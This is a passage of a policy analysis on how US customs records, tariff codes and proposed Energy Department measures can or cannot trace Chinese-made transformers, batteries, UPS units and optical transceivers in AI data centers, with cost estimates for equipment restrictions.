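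An importer or consignee can have its name and address withheld by sending CBP a certification, which lasts two years. It does not have to show that publication would harm its business, and it can also ask CBP to withhold the names of all its foreign suppliers. Foreign suppliers have no right to make these requests under the procedure, so Sanxing could hide its name on a US shipment only if the US importer or consignee made the request. CBP said that online requests cut the wait from 60 to 90 days to as little as 24 hours, according to V. Alexander's *CBP Announces New Electronic Manifest Confidentiality Request Application* (2020).

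A request for confidentiality can remove names from the data, but not the description, weight or ports. The Chinese transformer that federal officials diverted in 2019 weighed 500,000 pounds. A single piece that heavy would stand out, and local reports of a large delivery might then reveal the buyer. A container of battery cells would be much harder to identify.

Air cargo has no comparable public record because of a drafting mistake and a court ruling. In July 1996 Congress extended the disclosure law to aircraft manifests. That October it passed a correction that referred only to "a vessel manifest," according to Midpage's *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States*. The U.S. Code's *Manifests* still contains the garbled phrase "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest." Panjiva and Import Genius sued for the aircraft data, but the Second Circuit ruled in 2020 that the law requires disclosure only of vessel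 manifests.

A separate regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance electronic information for air, truck, and rail cargo* (2012), exempts advance data for air, truck and rail cargo from disclosure by default, along with importers' security filings for sea cargo. CBP can release these data in response to a specific request if their owner agrees in writing.

Public records therefore cover power equipment much better than computing equipment. Transformers and battery cells are heavy and usually travel by sea. Optical transceivers are small and valuable enough to fly, and the test servers come from Mexico by truck. Computing equipment accounts for most import spending in data center categories, but outsiders can trace few individual shipments of it.

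### The four purchases under their tariff codes

The first six digits of a US tariff code follow an international system, and the last four are specific to the United States. The table uses only the first six because they are enough to show which goods share a category.

| Item | Tariff code | Other goods under the same code | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | 8504.23, liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes | Transformers for utilities, factories and power plants | Who made the monitors and controls |
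| UPS | 8504.40, static converters | Solar inverters, phone chargers, computer power supplies | The Chinese cells |
| Servers | 8471.50, computer processing units | Desktop computers | The Chinese transceivers |
| Battery container | 8507.60, lithium-ion batteries, for the imported cells | Batteries for cars, phones and tools | The finished container and its firmware |

#### The large transformer

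Transformers have the most informative tariff code of the four. US codes divide liquid-filled transformers into three sizes, according to Panjiva's *Schneider Electric, ABB face national security tariffs, may need to transform supplies*. The largest size excludes the small units on neighborhood poles. But a utility substation and an AI campus can use the same kind of large transformer, so customs officers could tell which one a shipment was for only if they recognized the buyer or the address.

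If a construction contractor imports a transformer, its name and tax number can appear in both the importer and consignee fields. The contractor may be building a data center, a steelworks and a hospital in the same state, so those fields might not show which project the transformer is for. The contractor must keep its import records, so CBP could ask where the transformer went, but nobody has to report the destination unless CBP asks.

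An order can also arrive in several shipments, each with its own entry. Sanxing's contract, for example, could involve dozens of transformers on several ships. CBP's entry data do not group the entries by project. An analyst could try to match them by supplier, consignee and code, but would miss any shipments that came through a second importer.

#### The UPS

The customs entry would not list the Chinese cells inside the test UPS on their own line. If the manufacturer shipped the batteries in separate cabinets, however, the importer would normally declare them as lithium-ion batteries, and their Chinese origin might then appear. Import statistics can therefore attribute more or less of the same equipment to China, depending on how the manufacturer packs it.

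The code for the UPS is also the broadest of the four. It covers laptop power supplies, phone chargers and solar farm inverters, so a rise in imports under it provides almost no information about data centers.

#### The servers

The test servers enter as Mexican computer processing units, and their declared value includes the Chinese transceivers. The customs entry does not list the parts inside a finished machine. An importer would normally declare transceivers shipped separately under 8517.62, a code for equipment that sends and receives data. That code also covers network switches, Wi-Fi routers and smartwatches.

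Commerce could use its ICTS power to ban servers that contain Chinese transceivers, but CBP could not find those servers by searching its entry data for Chinese goods. It would have to get parts lists from the server makers or open the machines.

The maker field has a similar weakness. It holds a code that the importer builds from the country, company name, street number and city. A made-up firm called Northern Transformer, at 1250 Avenida Central in Monterrey, would be MXNORTRA1250MON whether its owner was Mexican or Chinese. Officials enforcing Executive Order 14421 would have to look up the owner elsewhere. For many goods, the code can also identify the shipper instead of the factory.

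#### The battery container

A US company assembles the test container, so it imports only the cells and perhaps some electronics. Customs data show that this company bought Chinese lithium-ion batteries. CBP has no record of the finished container's sale to the Texas campus because that sale is domestic. The customs data therefore can't distinguish these cells from identical ones that could end up in a container at a shopping mall.

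Customs records show even less about the firmware. The US tariff schedule does not treat telecommunications transmissions as goods, so the Chinese supplier can send an update over the internet without a customs entry. CBP also has no field for firmware already installed on a circuit board. Commerce can review such updates under its ICTS rules, but CBP does not give it a list of them.

#### Foreign-trade zones

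Foreign-trade zones make the timing and contents of shipments harder to follow. The zones are sites inside the United States where companies can store or process foreign goods before formally importing them. A warehouse in a zone can receive Chinese transceivers in March and release them in July. Zone users can also file a single entry for a week's releases, which may combine goods for several customers.

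A factory in a foreign-trade zone can turn imported parts into a different product before the customs entry. For goods subject to the January 2026 chip tariff, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) requires "privileged foreign" status, which fixes their classification when they enter the zone. If a zone factory built processor boards subject to the tariff into servers, the customs entry would list boards, even though the factory shipped finished servers.

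### The tariff exemption as a record of end use

The chip tariff gives U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) an unusual record of where some servers are going. An importer that wants the exemption for US data centers must put the code 9903.79.03 on the entry summary. For this purpose, CBP defines a US data center as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or producing synthetic data. The other exempt uses have their own codes.

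This code does record end use, but it covers few of the goods data centers buy. The tariff applies only to computer equipment and parts, so an importer cannot use the code for a transformer, a UPS or battery cells. The code also would not record the Chinese transceivers inside a server.

Even for servers, whether the customs record shows the intended use depends on the processor. Goods outside the tariff's two performance ranges are entered under code 9903.79.02, which doesn't state their use. In *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, a customs broker's guide, Gastelum (2026) advises importers to check the performance ranges first and consider an end-use exemption only if the product falls inside one. If the test servers contained Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which are too fast for the tariff, the importer would normally use 9903.79.02, and CBP would have no record that the servers were for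 a data center.

*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 almost free of the chip tariff, and credits the data center exemption. Some of these machines must have escaped the tariff because their processors were outside the ranges the tariff covers, so the widely quoted total is not a count of data center exemption claims.

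The importer decides whether to claim the exemption, which saves $25,000 on $100,000 of covered goods. January guidance from U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gives the code and the definition but does not require a certificate or the data center's address. EY (2026) advised companies in January to watch for certification rules and prepare their own records. For other tariff breaks based on use, such as those for farm machinery, CBP requires importers to keep and submit documents proving the actual use, according to White & Case.

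Gastelum recommends that the person who decides how the goods will be used sign a dated statement before the entry. Companies often fail to do this, because the employee who knows the use does not handle customs filings. A statement that named the campus would contain information missing from the code, but the importer would keep it on file until an officer asked for it.

CBP can use the claims to check duties and choose companies to audit. It could also share them with the Commerce Department, which had to report on the market for data center chips by 1 July 2026. That report was still unpublished in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The public cannot see individual claims, and published totals by ordinary tariff code do not separate them because importers report the value of the goods under that code.

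A broader chip tariff with the same exemption would produce many more claims, because importers of Blackwell servers would also need the exemption. In late October, CCIA, a technology industry group, was still warning against wider tariffs on data center equipment in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could add codes for a broader tariff quickly. It created the update with the nine codes for the current tariff on 15 January, one day after the President signed the proclamation, according to its *Harmonized System Update (HSU) 2601 and 2602* (2026).

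### What trade data can still reveal

#### The transformers at xAI's data center

Journalists have used import records to identify equipment at one large US data center. In late 2025 Oligarch Watch, a news site about the very rich, searched Datamyne's import records for CTC Property LLC, which manages the Tennessee site of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. CTC had imported at least eight shipments of oil-filled transformers from China since October 2024, totaling 2,218 metric tons in 1,069 packages. Popular Information republished the results in *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*.

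The search worked because the transformers happened to come by sea, the importer was an affiliate that the journalists could connect to xAI, and its name was available in the data. A contractor's name in the same field or a two-year confidentiality request might have hidden the connection.

The records do not show how many transformers xAI bought. The packages weighed about two tons on average, while a transformer above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes usually weighs well over ten tons, so many packages probably held smaller units or parts. The records also do not show how much of the site depends on Chinese equipment. xAI also bought transformers from Hyosung HICO, a South Korean company that builds some components in the United States. A purchase from a US factory would leave no import record for the finished unit.

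The shipping data that Popular Information cites establish that xAI, a US AI company with a Pentagon contract, bought a large quantity of Chinese power equipment. Popular Information calls the Chinese transformers a major security vulnerability, but the data cannot support that conclusion because they do not identify the monitors and controls or show whether anyone in China can reach them. xAI's only response to The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* was "Legacy Media Lies," which did not address the shipments.

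#### Combining several kinds of record

Other researchers have tried to fill the gaps by combining sources. Mabee's *Database of Chinese-Manufactured Transformers and Equipment in the U.S. Energy Sector* draws on Census data, purchase contracts and bills of lading, the shipping documents from which carriers compile manifests. One bill of lading records a 78,147-pound shipment of transformers from Jiangsu Huapeng to Green Mountain Power, a Vermont utility. Jiangsu Huapeng also made the transformer that officials diverted in 2019. For other units, the database can show only that they reached the United States, not where they went. Utilities are easier to find this way than data centers because many utilities publish contracts and import under their own names.

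Analysts can also use commercial databases to estimate trends for the whole industry. A chart in the Journal of Commerce (2026), based on S&P Global's PIERS database, sorts containers of data center imports into power, networking, cooling and computer hardware. Such a chart can show a surge in relevant equipment months before any company reports it. But a cooling unit for a data center may look much like one for a factory, and the chart leaves out everything that comes by truck or air.

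#### Rerouted goods

Shipment records can also reveal unusual routes. The supply chain company Altana used them to estimate that about $300 billion of goods a year avoid US tariffs by passing through Southeast Asia and Mexico, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rerouted US Imports Avoiding Trump Tariffs Top $300 Billion* (2026). In August, the White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) made a similar argument from national totals. China's direct share of US imports fell after the 2018 tariffs, while the share from countries the White House suspects of rerouting rose.

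The White House concedes that some of this shift reflects real changes in production and investment, and that the trend does not prove all the trade was illegal. The same doubt applies to the rise in transformer imports from Vietnam. Records of individual shipments are better evidence than national totals, because an analyst may be able to see a Vietnamese company receive transformers and send on similar ones a few weeks later. But someone still has to visit the factory to find out how much work the company does on the transformers.

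#### Servers between Malaysia and China

Analysts can also compare the records of the exporting and importing countries. Juniewicz did this for the research group Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference. A smuggler has reason to lie to Malaysian customs officers but less reason to lie to Chinese ones, because selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out.

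Two countries' figures rarely match, even for honest trade, partly because importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporting countries usually do not. Goods sent through Hong Kong can also distort the comparison, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*. If a Malaysian exporter declared Hong Kong as the destination, China might still record the servers as Malaysian. Freight cannot explain a sixfold difference, but trade through Hong Kong might explain part of it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with the declarations, but weaker evidence of how many chips were smuggled.

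Seizures in Malaysia show how false declarations can produce such a gap. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at the country's main airport stopped 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The paperwork described them as electric components. They were in transit from one Asian country to another without the permit that Malaysia requires. In June, officers had seized 72 servers labeled "computer components," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Officials linked both shipments to the same smuggling group but did not name the final destination in the October case, so it does not prove that those servers were going to China.

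Both seizures took place in the airport's free trade zone. If officers had missed the servers, Malaysian statistics might have listed them as electrical parts or omitted them, while the receiving country could have recorded them as servers. A US importer that wanted to avoid a ban on Chinese equipment could likewise declare a false description or origin. Comparing US imports with Chinese exports might reveal a large scheme, but not which data center had bought the goods.

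#### Counting the equipment on site

A physical count can provide a check on trade records. Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China, although Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none did. Manufacturers can also sometimes trace individual machines. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips was one it had shipped to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*, 2026).

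The same method could connect US customs entries to a campus. An inspector with access to the site could read the makers' names and serial numbers on the transformers, open a server to identify its transceivers, and match the equipment to the importers' files. CBP can demand an importer's records, but an operator that bought everything through contractors may not have filed any entries itself.

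## Proposals for tracking and screening equipment, and the cost of restrictions

Data center owners can find out things that customs officers cannot, such as who writes a battery's firmware and which suppliers can log in to the battery. On 9 September 2026, the Energy Department asked owners for this kind of information in a request for public comments on how to carry out Executive Order 14421.

### What owners know about their equipment

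Four of the department's questions concern equipment already in place. Ampyx Cyber summarizes them as follows:

- D-1: What do owners record about each piece of equipment, what is commonly missing, and how could someone estimate a device's origin and risk without it? The examples include the manufacturer, country of manufacture, firmware version, remote-access routes and the wait for a replacement.
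- D-2: What can owners do short of removing equipment, and how should the department compare the cost of each measure with the risk that remains? The examples include isolating the equipment on its own network, replacing its firmware, changing the maintenance company and keeping spares.
- D-3: What should the department consider before it orders an owner to disconnect or remove equipment, and what studies should support the decision?
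- D-4: How should the department check that safeguards keep working?

The Texas operator could answer D-1 fairly easily for some of its equipment. The large transformer has a plate with its maker's name and serial number, and its monitors are labeled too. Each optical transceiver stores a vendor name and serial number in a memory chip that the server or switch can read, so software could list every transceiver on the campus in minutes. However, the vendor name may be the brand that sold the transceiver rather than the Chinese factory that made it.

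The UPS and the battery container would take more work. The UPS label lists the company that built the cabinet, which may be the only one that knows where the cells came from. The battery's management system can report its firmware version, but to learn who can change that firmware, the operator would have to read the service contract and check the firewall logs for outside connections.

Comments closed on 9 October. Industry groups objected to restrictions based on geography. Bonner (2026), in *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback*, reports widespread concern about the order and quotes the plea "Let's not reinvent the wheel." The AE+AI Coalition took the other side, telling the department in a comment letter that it urgently needed to secure the grid against foreign equipment. Targeted News Service published the letter on 14 October.

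The industry was already making some of its complaints in 2020, when the solar industry's trade association told the department that the ambiguity of the first grid order had "caused a great amount of uncertainty" for developers and their investors, according to POWER Magazine. The association's complaint had merit, because officials never settled what the order meant.

### Import licenses and declarations of use

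The Commerce Department already runs a licensing system to count imports. Anyone importing steel must apply online for a license and put its number on the customs entry summary. The application lists the importer, manufacturer, quantity and value. Since 2020, importers have also had to state the country where the steel was first melted and poured, which may differ from the country of origin that customs records. Commerce issues the license automatically and for free, and publishes totals from the applications. It runs a similar system for aluminum.

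A license for data center equipment could require importers to state where the goods will be used and who made their most important parts, neither of which customs forms record. For the large transformer, the importer could name the campus and the maker of the controls. For the UPS, a question about the battery cells would serve the same purpose as the question about molten steel. The license would be less useful for the servers, because a server has thousands of parts and officials would have to pick a few, such as the transceivers, for importers to trace.

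The battery container would still not need a license, since it never crosses the border as a finished product. Its US assembler would need one for the Chinese cells but might not yet know which customer would get them. The system would also depend on applicants being honest, because Commerce issues a license without checking the goods first.

Nobody seems to have formally proposed import licensing for data center equipment. McGuireWoods's list of the request's topics includes tracing supply chains and setting data standards, but not import licensing. A cheaper first step would be to split the broad tariff codes. A separate code for optical transceivers would distinguish them from Wi-Fi routers in the monthly statistics, although it would not show who bought them.

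End-use declarations work in a similar way, but the importer makes a legal promise that its answer is true. Under the existing exemption from the January 2026 chip tariff, an importer that declares its servers are for a US data center pays no duty. Customs officers could extend such declarations to transformers and batteries by adding codes to the entry summary.

An importer saves money under the chip tariff by naming a data center, but under a security rule the same answer could invite an investigation, so the importer would have reason to write "general industrial use." A distributor that had not yet sold the goods might write that truthfully. Declarations would therefore work best for transformers, which factories build for one customer and one site, and worst for UPS units stocked in a warehouse. A second declaration at installation would correct this and could also cover battery containers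 assembled in the US.

### Parts lists and laboratory tests

A hardware bill of materials lists a product's components and who made them. A software bill of materials does the same for the product's code, including the free software libraries that most firmware contains. When researchers find a flaw in one of those libraries, an owner with such a list can look up which devices are affected instead of waiting for each manufacturer to disclose it.

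The FCC has proposed collecting both kinds of list for devices that need its certification. Among the test items, the lists would show the Chinese cells in the UPS, the transceivers in the servers and the controller chips in the battery's management system. They would add little information about the transformer's coils and core.

A parts list leaves a serious gap in protection against sabotage because it can name every library in a battery's firmware without showing that an engineer in China can replace that firmware at any time. A regulator would have to ask separately who holds the keys that approve updates. Manufacturers also resist handing over lists that competitors would like to see, and suppliers further up the chain may refuse to provide them. The Commerce Department faced this resistance with its rule on connected cars. It first proposed that carmakers submit bills of materials,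 then dropped the requirement and let them certify that they had investigated their suppliers.

Laboratory tests can check what manufacturers report. The Energy Department's laboratories, for example, searched inverters for hidden radios. Frank Willey, writing in the analysis by Derentz and colleagues, wants the department to concentrate on battery management systems from adversary countries, because someone could manipulate them remotely. He notes that the department has already published a framework for assessing foreign components in batteries, inverters and transformers.

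He chose a good target, because a laboratory can examine a management system on a bench and watch what it tries to contact, whereas examining a large transformer means moving hundreds of tons of steel and oil. But the result applies only to the firmware version tested. If the supplier sends an update every month and the laboratory takes three months to test each one, the laboratory will never catch up. Testing would protect the container only if someone also stopped the supplier from installing untested updates.

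### Approved vendors

The order allows the Energy Secretary to publish a list of prequalified vendors and equipment, and the department has asked what the criteria should be. Buyers could then choose from the list before signing a contract, which would be far better than learning of a problem after a transformer has arrived.

Morgan Lewis lists the review and withdrawal of approvals as an open issue. This matters because a manufacturer could be sold, or could hire a Chinese company to maintain its software, soon after being approved. Approving individual products and requiring manufacturers to report such changes would be safer than approving everything a company makes, but it would also mean many more applications for a department that is short of staff.

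An approved list could lengthen the queue for transformers too. If the department approved four manufacturers, buyers would send those four the orders they had previously spread among ten. Large firms with compliance departments would probably get approval first.

Of the four purchases, approval would help most with the UPS, because approving the model would remove any doubt about its Chinese cells. The Chinese transformer probably would not qualify. The servers would not need approval, and the US-assembled battery container probably would not either.

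### Isolation and control of remote access

An owner can also leave the equipment where it is and restrict who can reach it. For the battery container, this might involve the following steps:

1. Put the management system on its own network, with no direct route to the internet or to the servers.
2. Block all outgoing connections except those on a short list.
3. Make the supplier log in through a computer that the operator controls, for a limited time and with a recording of the session.
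4. Have the operator or a US contractor test each update and install it.

The Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), whose members buy a great deal of foreign equipment and want to keep access to it, favors this approach. SEIA (2026) argues that well-implemented technical and organizational controls can protect solar and storage equipment while keeping the benefits of remote access, such as installing security patches. It also points out that changes now under way will bring more inverter-based power plants under the grid's mandatory cybersecurity standards. Those standards already require operators of the more important grid control systems to be able to see a vendor's remote session and cut it off. However, they apply to registered grid companies, which normally don't include data centers that only consume power.

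Network isolation would protect the battery container more than any other tool discussed here. It would prevent the supplier from sending an update to hundreds of sites at once, and it would work wherever the container was made. The operator could protect the transformer's monitors and the UPS in the same way, but not the transceivers, because the network needs them to carry its traffic.

The main weakness of isolation is that it has to be maintained. A technician who opens a connection for an urgent repair may forget to close it. A small operator may have no one who can judge an update, so step 4 would mean installing whatever the supplier sends. A hidden radio would bypass the firewall. Isolation also doesn't help if a supplier stops selling, so the department's mention of spares in D-2 matters as much as its mention of networks.

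PJM (2026), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, already asks for data on spare equipment under a reliability standard. If a company's stock of spares could leave major transmission equipment unavailable and a replacement would take a year or more, PJM must study how the grid would perform without it. The standard doesn't require anyone to buy a spare. Campus owners could do the same study for their own transformers.

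### A register of installed equipment

The order published by the White House directs the Energy Secretary, together with other officials, to recommend ways to "identify, inventory, isolate, monitor, or replace" risky grid equipment. The most ambitious inventory would be a national register, in which owners would report the fields in question D-1 for each large device and update them whenever its firmware or maintenance company changed.

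A register would include the battery container, which customs records miss, because it would list the equipment installed at each site. It would be equally useful for equipment that arrived years ago. If a supplier turned hostile, or researchers found a flaw like those in the Deye and Solarman platforms, officials could learn within hours how many megawatts were exposed and whom to call. At present they would have to call utilities and guess at the exposure of data centers.

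The register itself would be valuable to attackers because it would show which firmware each site uses. Federal law allows the department to withhold sensitive grid information from the public, but that doesn't prevent theft. Identifying each site by a code number and storing the addresses elsewhere would reduce the damage from a leak.

It is also unclear who would have to report. A register under the order would cover only grid equipment, so it would exclude servers and transceivers, and the operator of the test UPS could argue that the UPS should be excluded too. The department would need to settle the order's scope before it could tell owners what to count.

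### What restrictions cost

All of these tools cost money, but an outright ban can add years of delay. Derentz and colleagues cite North American Electric Reliability Corporation figures showing that transformers took about 120 weeks to arrive after being ordered in 2024, and large ones took as many as 210 weeks. Utilities report paying four to six times what they paid before 2022. Demand is still growing. According to Utility Dive, US electric utilities plan to invest $1.1 trillion between 2025 and 2029, or about $220 billion a year, up from $130 billion a year over the previous decade.

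New US factories will help, but slowly. In September 2025 Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million plant in Virginia for large transformers, which it expected to open in 2028. The plant may still rely on imported steel. Most transformer cores use grain-oriented electrical steel, whose magnetic properties reduce energy losses, and only Cleveland-Cliffs makes it in the United States.

The government regards the shortage itself as a security problem. On 20 April 2026 the president determined that the supply chains for grid equipment, including distribution transformers and core steel, are essential to national defense, according to the Department of Energy (2026). In June the department asked how its efficiency standards for distribution transformers, which take effect in 2029, would affect supply.

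Martucci (2026), in *Trump grid order likely to cause energy storage delays, cancellations*, reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects the order to cause delays and cancellations of battery storage projects. The firm sees more near-term risk for battery storage than for other industries. But its forecast also accounts for earlier executive actions and Treasury Department guidance on Chinese content in subsidized projects, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

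Companies in the United States installed 20 gigawatt-hours of battery storage in the second quarter of 2026, according to SEIA's *Energy Storage Market Outlook Q3 2026* (2026). At the start of 2026, US cell factories could produce about that much in a year. Even if those factories have since doubled their capacity, a ban on Chinese cells would leave a gap that Korean and Japanese suppliers could not fill quickly.

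Projects were running late before the order, which makes its effect harder to measure. Bloomberg Government's *Nearly 60 Gigawatts of US Clean Power Stalled, Trade Group Finds* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a trade group counted 59 gigawatts of delayed clean energy projects, with an average delay of 19 months. The causes included slow grid connections, regulatory barriers and supply shortages. Nearly half of the data centers planned for 2026 also face delay or cancellation for lack of transformers, switchgear or batteries, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the aggregator Particle News. That figure is secondhand and combines delays of any length with cancellations.

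For now, the main new burden is uncertainty. Jones Day's *Federal Actions Banning Foreign Grid Equipment Cause Uncertainty for Energy Infrastructure Projects* (2026) warns of potential delays because developers don't know which equipment the department will prohibit on top of the FCC's inverter ban. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expect compliance to make projects slower and more expensive.

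A narrow rule would cost much less. One person interviewed by Deseret News (2026) expected no effect on electricity rates if officials restricted only the inverters that control wind, solar and batteries. Rocky Mountain Power, a Utah utility that began removing foreign security threats years ago, doesn't seem to expect higher rates either. Household rates are a poor guide to the cost for data centers, however, because a ban on inverters would immediately affect a developer that needs a battery to get its grid connection early.

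The evidence is mixed on whether other suppliers could replace Chinese optical transceivers. Liu (2026), in *US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers*, describes possible restrictions as an opportunity for other manufacturers. Counterpoint and Cignal AI estimate that those manufacturers would need at least a year to take advantage of it. A ban on new models alone would give them some of that time.

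### How a blocked transformer delays a campus

Suppose the Texas operator orders its Chinese transformer on 1 September 2026, with delivery in 120 weeks, the 2024 average. The unit would arrive in December 2028. Suppose the Energy Secretary then blocks the purchase after 60 weeks, in October 2027, and the operator immediately orders a replacement from a Korean company.

| | Weeks after the first order | Date |
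|---|---|---|
| Original delivery | 120 | December 2028 |
| Secretary blocks the purchase | 60 | October 2027 |
| New delivery, 120-week wait | 180 | February 2030 |
| New delivery, 210-week wait | 270 | November 2031 |

The campus loses 60 weeks if the second wait is as long as the first, and nearly three years if it is 210 weeks. The loss would be greater if the Chinese company had promised delivery in under 120 weeks, and faster delivery is one reason to buy from China. Finished buildings would have no power, and servers bought for the original opening date would sit in storage while newer processors came onto the market.

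The operator could limit the damage by looking for a refurbished transformer, as Crusoe did in Abilene, or by generating its own power for a while. It could also have designed the substation with several smaller units, so that one missing transformer would idle only part of the campus.

The timing of the decision matters more than any of this. If the Secretary had ruled in the first week, the operator would have lost one week plus any difference between the two suppliers' delivery times. Each week between the order and the ruling adds a week to the delay. The department could therefore considerably reduce the delays caused by a strict policy by deciding early, through approved lists or quick answers to buyers who ask.

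### Delay or safeguards

Supporters of restrictions can accept a delay because it is temporary, while a transformer or battery stays in place for decades. Landon Derentz of the Atlantic Council, who co-wrote the analysis cited above, welcomes the power to disconnect and remove risky equipment as a step toward a more secure grid. On this view, every Chinese-controlled battery installed during the current shortage adds to what China could switch off in a crisis, and the shortage does not justify that risk.

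Their best answer to the advocates of safeguards is that one careful operator can isolate a battery, but the country would need hundreds of operators to keep doing so for twenty years, including those that change owners or cut their security staff. The department admits in its question D-4 that nobody yet has a good way to check.

The best counterargument is that waiting for equipment also weakens security. An operator that can't get a new transformer keeps an old one running, and a utility without spares takes longer to recover from a storm or an attack. Morgan Bazilian, also a co-author, supports protecting the grid but stresses that the United States will need allied suppliers to do so, because supply bottlenecks already threaten reliability.

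The two sides disagree most when they discuss "Chinese equipment" in general. A three-year delay is very hard to justify for a transformer whose controls come from a US company, and it is equally hard to justify leaving a Chinese supplier in control of a battery container's firmware. Transferring control of the firmware updates to a US company would remove most of that danger in months, without waiting for US battery-cell factories. If the supplier refused to hand over its code, the department would have good reason to stop further purchases and set a date for replacing the management systems already installed.
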